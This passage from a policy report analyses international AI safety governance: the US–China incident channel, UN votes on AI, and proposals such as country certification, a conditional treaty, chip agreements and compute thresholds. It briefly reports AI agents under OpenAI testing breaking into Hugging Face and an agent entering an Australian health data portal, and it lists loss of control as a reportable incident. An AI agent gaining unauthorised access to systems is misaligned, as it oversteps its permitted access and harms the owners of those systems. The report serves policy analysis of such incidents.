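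The threshold for an alert is also undecided. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. But before the two governments could agree on when to alert each other, both would need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

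The reporting deadlines in California's and New York's laws, mostly measured in days, would be too long for a crisis. The reports also go to state governments, which have no part in the channel with China. The company itself may not know what happened at first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the company's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible to 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government could have spent a week looking for a culprit before the US government had any information to share.

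It is also unclear who would answer a call about an AI incident. Triolo expects each side to need technical staff to do this, perhaps at its AI safety institute. Sisson says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Even if a line exists, there is no guarantee that anyone will pick up. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

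Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step, the leaders' approval yields "a channel rather than a process". Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, and it has little wish to reveal how its systems fail. Triolo likewise expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

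### The dispute over AI governance at the United Nations

The United States has been willing to discuss AI risks with China but not to give the UN a role in regulating them. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that in September 2026, the month of Xi's visit, the American representative told the Security Council that his country opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation.

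In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a global dialogue on its governance (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American official said the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that her government would not give authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian states might influence (Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*).

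By November 2026 states were much more divided. Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, proposed a resolution on the work of the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* and other Russian reports give 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer than half of the participating states supported it. The supporters included Brazil, China and India, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

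The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. It calls for wider access to the technology for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states. It does not cover military uses. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its discussions had begun. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, dismissed such arguments as tricks to delay important decisions.

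This vote is weak evidence about safety rules. States were not voting on a test, a threshold or a limit, and many of those that voted no had accepted the panel and the dialogue a year earlier. Some may have been voting partly against Russia. The vote is better evidence about where a first mover could take such a rule. A UN committee can adopt a text by majority, so a reluctant state cannot veto it. But the United States, home to most of the leading developers, was among the states outvoted here, and a committee resolution gives it no reason to comply.

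The bilateral channel, by contrast, includes only the two states with the most advanced AI, which is consistent with Victor's argument for small groups. But it excludes the Australian government, whose health data portal an OpenAI agent entered.

### New duties and restated policies

| Step | Effect on duties |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2012 | New duty for the US military: most autonomous weapons need senior review |
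| American, British and French promises on nuclear use, 2022 | None: existing policy made public |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Public promises by the endorsing states, mostly existing practice for the United States |
| Biden and Xi on nuclear use, 2024 | A first shared promise with China, but probably existing practice for both |
| General Assembly resolutions on weapons and AI, 2023–26 | No limits on weapons: they make demands and requests that states can ignore |
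| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | New promise to set up a channel, but no known duty to use it |
| Geneva conference, November 2026 | A mandate to keep talking until 2028 |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Probably none, and no joint text |
| UN committee vote on AI governance, November 2026 | None |

The clearest new duty in the table is one the United States imposed on its own military. Between states, the incident channel is the main step that calls for governments to do something new.

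Restating a policy can still be useful. If the Chinese government automated part of its launch decision now, it would break a promise to the United States, which was not the case before 2024. The statement also gives officials who want to keep humans in charge something to cite against colleagues who prefer speed. By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, a promise this easy to keep proves little, but there is some reason for optimism in the nuclear case because leaders rarely want to share the power to start a nuclear war with another person or a machine.

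The incident channel could later be backed by a duty to report, as the original hotline was. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, with no obligation to use it. In 1971 they agreed separately to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They were rivals throughout, and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. A duty to report AI accidents would be harder to write, because a nuclear detonation is unmistakable, while an AI agent in a foreign network may look like any other hacker.

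## Proposals for shared AI safety standards

The joint AI texts that governments and companies have signed so far either contain no duty to stop or name nobody to enforce one. Some researchers have designed stricter arrangements, since they don't need anyone's signature to propose them. The five proposals below differ most in whom they bind and how they treat countries that stay out. In the table, "safety institutes" are government bodies that test advanced AI models, and "operations" are the computing steps used to train one.

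| Proposal | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries (2023) | States, through their own law | Training a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations | National regulators, audited by an international body | Members refuse their AI products and perhaps deny them chips |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | States, including the US and China | A computing threshold that safety institutes set | Safety institutes and accredited private auditors | Nothing specified |
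| Standards from safety institutes (2024) | Nobody, until a law adopts the standard | Whatever that law says | Whoever enforces that law | Nothing |
| Domestic rules, then an agency, then a chips agreement (2024) | Developers first, then states | A training run at the frontier, then about 10²⁶ operations | National regulators, later an international agency | No large imports of advanced chips |
| US–China vocabulary (2026) | Two governments, at most politically | A risk that reaches an agreed level | Nobody, until the two sides attach a duty to it | Nothing |

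### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while national regulators would oversee companies. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into its own law and show that it can enforce them. The idea comes partly from civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines and leaves any bans to national regulators.

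The paper suggests, as one possible standard, separate licences for large developers, for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The threshold for models is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer, so a company that ignored the rule would have trouble finding anywhere to train its models.

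Certified countries would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. In the stronger version of the plan, a country must write these restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments are normally tempted to leave punishing outsiders to others, because a government that decides to act must bear the cost. Under this plan, the restrictions would apply by default unless a government changed the rules. This partly addresses doubts about whether threats to restrict trade are credible. The paper concedes that the arrangement is brittle, because the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

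The import ban looks like the hardest part to carry out. Nobody can tell by looking at a car which AI model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues describe how timber certifiers solve a similar problem with planks by auditing every owner between the forest and the shop. Doing the same for every product made with the help of AI would be a far larger job. Members would probably enforce the ban only against AI services.

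Certification extends a company's voluntary rule to every certified country and makes it law there. But it excludes military AI, where progress is likely to be slower, according to the paper. Checking is also indirect, because the organisation audits regulators, and it monitors companies only if their government asks. Small countries might well ask, since this would save them the cost of building their own agency.

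### A treaty with the power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and outlines a treaty. The treaty would apply above a computing threshold that safety institutes set and revise. Institutes or other public bodies would test each model during and after training, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty is apparently called conditional because the pause depends on this finding, whereas a conditional commitment depends on what a rival does.

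Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use. Governments could also track chip shipments through customs data, look for data centres by satellite and carry out inspections, perhaps at short notice, as the chemical weapons treaty allows.

This is the most stringent of the five designs. It covers government and military models, and it can stop a model before its training is finished. Its weak point is getting countries to join. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective, but the provisions they list include no penalty for staying out. They consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising incentives, but the treaty includes neither.

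The treaty also relies on each safety institute to stop its own country's companies. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Ziosi and others suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. The American government would then have to accept a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa, much as if each player in the two-developer game reported its own breaches.

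Today's institutes also lack the authority that the treaty assumes. According to Asia Society, no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and China has a similar problem. An executive order of June 2026 asked American agencies to design a scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, but the scheme is voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing.

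### Standards written by safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes, more modestly, that the institutes write or help write technical standards. It compares three options for who would take part. The first is the ten governments and the EU that originally signed the Seoul Declaration at the 2024 summit. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other signatories. The third is the existing AI committee of ISO and IEC, where the institutes would advise their national standards bodies.

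| Membership | Speed of writing and revising | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Open to all states | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

These ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The last row is a little odd, because it gives the group with the least expertise a subject that the American standards agency had listed as needing more basic research. The general idea is still sensible. Like-minded countries can agree on how much risk is too much, rivals may be able to agree on what to do in an emergency, and everyone needs the same terms.

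A standard from any of these groups would add precision but no legal duty. Under the paper's proposal, other countries would ideally copy the institutes' standards voluntarily, much as companies have sometimes followed EU rules outside the EU. This seems most likely for test methods, which help a regulator do its job, and least likely for thresholds, which may cost a country's companies money. The proposal also needed governments to give their institutes more staff and a wider mandate, and some of the eleven governments had not yet set one up in 2024.

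### Domestic rules first, chips later

Other proposals start with an international body. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts at home. Governments would first require developers to assess the risks of a very large training run in advance, protect their models from theft, accept audits of data centres and pass independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules and check whether countries and companies followed them. Finally, the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them would agree to sell large quantities only to states whose rules the agency had found adequate. (The paper also imagines a joint American and allied project to train frontier models, which is a separate idea.)

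The chips agreement supplies the penalty, which could be heavy. New generations of chips appear so often that a country can't stay competitive by stockpiling old ones. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where each controlled item has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from only six companies.

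This proposal has the most developed plan of the five for checking compliance, but it leaves inspections until last. Belfield points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections about thirteen years after its founding. A developer that adopts a strict rule today might wait as long for anyone to inspect its rivals. Belfield argues that each step is useful by itself, which is true of domestic rules but less clear for the steps between those rules and inspections. The plan depended on the AI summits to turn national thresholds into common ones, but at the Paris summit governments did little more than note what companies had promised.

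The sequence also leaves out the country whose participation matters most. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to American export controls and worries about espionage. The allies would then agree on a strict text, which China would face mainly as a condition for buying chips.

### A common vocabulary for Washington and Beijing

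In 2026 Liu Chong, of a Chinese state think tank, proposed that China and the United States agree on a vocabulary of risks and response levels. This would require much less of the two governments than a treaty would. It could still be useful, because they have set up a channel for AI incidents but have not publicly defined what counts as an incident.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests borrowing the three categories in the International AI Safety Report, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunction and systemic risks. Response levels would indicate how serious a case is. In a hypothetical scheme, level 1 might mean that a company fixes the problem itself, level 2 that it tells its government, and level 3 that its government tells the other government. An official who received a message about a "level 3 malfunction" would know that the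 sender was reporting an accident and considered it serious.

The levels would need tests to determine which one applies. Without them, a government could rate its own accidents at level 2, and it would have a reason to if level 3 means admitting a failure to a rival. A shared vocabulary therefore makes later rules more precise, but it doesn't bind the parties until they attach a duty to it.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes that companies report critical incidents within about 72 hours, the deadline New York has chosen. Its list includes the theft of a model, an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, the failure of safeguards against biological misuse and a significant loss of control.

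The text would have to define when the 72 hours begin. In the Hugging Face case, a 72-hour period starting with the attack would have ended days before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. If the period starts with the discovery, a company can gain time by investigating slowly. Requiring companies to report suspicious activity first and explain it later would avoid both problems but cause some false alarms.

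American proposals for the dialogue are similarly cautious. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow agenda and cite the two countries' military talks on safety at sea as a precedent. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want officials to exchange technical best practices without negotiating an agreement or discussing export controls. If they are right about how much the two countries can discuss, export controls, Belfield's main source of leverage, would be unavailable in the talks where they would matter most.

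### Converting the biological weapons rule

In the invented example, one of twenty developers promised, "We will not deploy a model that gives real help with making biological weapons until outside experts have tested its safeguards." Sixteen companies then adopted a joint version that instead promised "appropriate measures". The certification plan and the conditional treaty would each change different words in the promise.

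Certification first replaces the "we" in a unilateral rule with "each certified country", which must pass a law that applies to every developer in its territory. Suppose ten of the twenty developers are in one country, six in a second and four in a third. Three countries then decide whether to join, instead of twenty companies. A reluctant company can't refuse on its own if all three countries join. But if the second country stays out, the rule covers none of its six companies, including any that would have signed voluntarily.

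The next change is to the trigger. A regulator has to decide which models to test before it knows which are dangerous, so the rule would apply to every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and the test would check whether a model can help with biological weapons. Many harmless models would have to be tested. A small, specialised model with extensive knowledge of biology might be exempt, although the original promise covered it.

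The drafters could easily drop "outside experts" from the joint rule at this point, because the certification plan's licensing scheme lets either the developer or a third party evaluate a model. They would have to add that the evaluator must be independent. Otherwise the joint rule would be weaker than the original on the point that made the original worth copying.

The drafters would also find that the first developer promised to wait until experts had tested the safeguards, but not until the safeguards had passed. A well-meaning company might never notice this gap, but a law has to specify what result permits a release and who decides. The joint version would therefore probably require the national regulator's approval, making it stricter on this point than the developer's rule.

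The conditional treaty changes the rule more. It applies to governments and armed forces as well as companies, and to training as well as deployment. "Will not deploy" becomes "will not continue to develop", which is a much more expensive promise for a company that has already spent heavily on a half-trained model. A state safety institute replaces the outside experts. Because the treaty covers unacceptable risk in general, the biological rule would need its own annex to define "real help".

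Scholefield and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti that could supply such a definition. Righetti would design tests by working backwards from a result that would persuade policymakers, such as one from a randomised trial with non-experts. An annex could define a model as giving real help if twice as many volunteers complete a harmless stand-in task with it as without it. Such a trial takes months, so the institute would need an interim rule.

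The treaty's outline is ambiguous about what should happen after an inconclusive test. It says that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but also that states should pause development if an institute finds that it does. An inconclusive test would fail to meet the first standard without triggering the pause in the second. Tests of biological risk have often been inconclusive, so the choice between these two wordings could matter more than the choice of threshold.

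| Part of the rule | One developer's promise | Certification | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | "We" | "Each certified country shall ensure that no developer in its territory" | "Each party shall ensure that no developer, public or private, civilian or military" |
| Conduct | "will not deploy" | "deploys" | "continues to train or deploys" |
| Trigger | "a model that gives real help with making biological weapons" | "a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations" | "a model above the current threshold" |
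| Condition | "until outside experts have tested its safeguards" | "until independent experts have tested it for such help and the national regulator has approved its safeguards" | "unless a safety institute is satisfied, at each agreed stage, that it does not give such help as the annex defines it" |

The certification and treaty versions are both longer and more binding than the promise of "appropriate measures", and a breach of either would be easier to show. Neither lets the first developer interpret the rule itself. Under certification, the regulator in the developer's own country decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and the international organisation can object only to how that regulator works in general. Under the treaty, the institutes can also change the threshold.

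### Thresholds go out of date

All the designs that use a computing threshold have the same problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Suppose better methods halve the number of operations needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today could then be trained with fewer than 10²⁴ in about three years and four months, and would drop out of the licensing system without becoming any safer. Cheaper chips also let developers use more computation, which puts ordinary models above the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and waste regulators' time on harmless ones.

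Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers needed far less computing power or could spread a training run over many small sites. Researchers also disagree on what computing power to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add later improvements and the computing power a model uses when it answers.

The usual reply is that the parties can revise the compute threshold, but no treaty conference can do so as often as may be necessary. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied such thresholds, think a revision every couple of months may be needed. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and one would have governments review the threshold every year in Geneva. Leaving revisions to experts at the AI safety institutes would be faster, but a government that delegates this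 power accepts in advance that its companies may face duties it never approved. If every revision needs unanimous consent instead, Underdal's law implies that each one can be only as strict as the least willing government will accept.

Another reply is to consider capability as well as computing power. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed an international threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations combined with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art, according to GCSP. If a model must meet both conditions, the rule would miss a dangerous model efficient enough to stay below the computing threshold. If either condition is enough, the rule would cover that model, but someone would have to test smaller models to identify it. Computing power is best justified as a first filter, since a regulator can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do.

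### Inspection and secrets

Governments and companies fear that inspectors will pass secrets to a rival. Belfield notes that this fear led the American pharmaceutical industry to lobby in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. AI developers have at least as much to lose, because a training method is easier to copy than a factory.

Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors out of the leading companies, but they admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because writing good international standards may still require knowledge of the latest methods. If a company has found a way to train models ten times more efficiently, the threshold ought to change, but explaining why to an international body could give the method away. A regulator can estimate efficiency from the computing power a model used and how well it performs, without learning the method.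 A country could also recommend a standard without giving its reasons, though other countries would be less likely to adopt it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a related problem after the Gulf War of 1991, when it began to accept intelligence from governments about secret nuclear sites. It let only a few employees see this intelligence, made them sign confidentiality agreements, and allowed governments to brief its director general in private. These precautions protect the intelligence a government chooses to share, but they don't help if it would rather share nothing.

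Belfield proposes limiting how much inspectors examine. They could check a few randomly chosen racks in a data centre for tampering with the monitoring equipment. A regulator could also send coded challenges to random chips over a network. The regulator would not see what a chip is computing, but a late reply may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run.

These methods protect secrets well because they reveal so little, but that also limits the rules they can support. They could show that a company had trained a large model without a licence, but not whether a model helps with biological weapons or whether its safeguards work. That requires examining the model itself, so a rule about safeguards will always require more trust, or more intrusion, than a limit on computing power. This is a reason to have national regulators test the models and to use foreign inspectors only for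 the chips.

### Small clubs and universal bodies

Critics say the smaller groups lack legitimacy. aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, summarises one expert's view that global AI governance can't be a closed club of a few technological powers and has to include the Global South. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations instead. It argues that export controls have reduced the room for cooperation without effectively stopping AI from spreading. Most of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, which the controls affect directly. However, one of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the certification plan.

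Belfield concedes that a chips agreement could look as unfair as the nuclear treaty that inspired it, since some states would keep a dangerous capability that others could not acquire. But Belfield argues that export controls exist anyway, and that an agreement would at least tell excluded countries how to regain access. That is a fair point if the conditions for access concern safety alone. Excluded countries would have less reason to believe it if the United States kept adding other conditions, and Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips.

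A say in the organisation's decisions might help more. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI, and reserving other seats for states that have no frontier developers. Leading countries would keep enough influence to stay in the organisation, and the list of leaders would change as others caught up.

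A universal body has the opposite weakness. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* notes that their AI committee can start a revision at any time, so part of the delay is habit. But the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers by 2024, and a larger membership brings more disagreement about what a revision should say.

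Several of the proposals would therefore combine the two approaches. The Seoul signatories could write a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO and IEC. Trager and colleagues would set a global minimum and allow aligned states to adopt stricter rules among themselves. The Basel accord on bank capital spread from a small group in roughly this way, but from the start it restrained banks in the countries that wrote it. Countries would be less willing to join an AI club that mainly restrained outsiders.

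### When a weak text comes first

A vocabulary or a reporting deadline is easier to agree on than a duty to stop. The danger is that governments will then consider the subject settled. Companies that comply with the weak rule have a reason to defend it, and a first mover that asks for more will probably be told that an international standard already exists.

Defenders of a gradual approach reply that strong rules often begin as weak ones. GCSP argues that civil aviation and nuclear safety both grew out of narrow, practical steps. The Montreal Protocol followed the weaker Vienna Convention, which supports this view, although the ozone hole was discovered between the two. New York's experience is evidence against it, because negotiators there could use California's milder law as a model for weakening a stricter bill.

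The design of the first text probably makes some difference. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, favour a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. To keep it from staying vague, they would list the intended protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them, and immediately set up a system for checking compliance. A first text could also state that its rules are a minimum and that any party may keep stricter ones. In the biological weapons example, sixteen companies might then promise "appropriate measures" now and commit to agreeing on a test within a year, so everyone would know if they missed the deadline.
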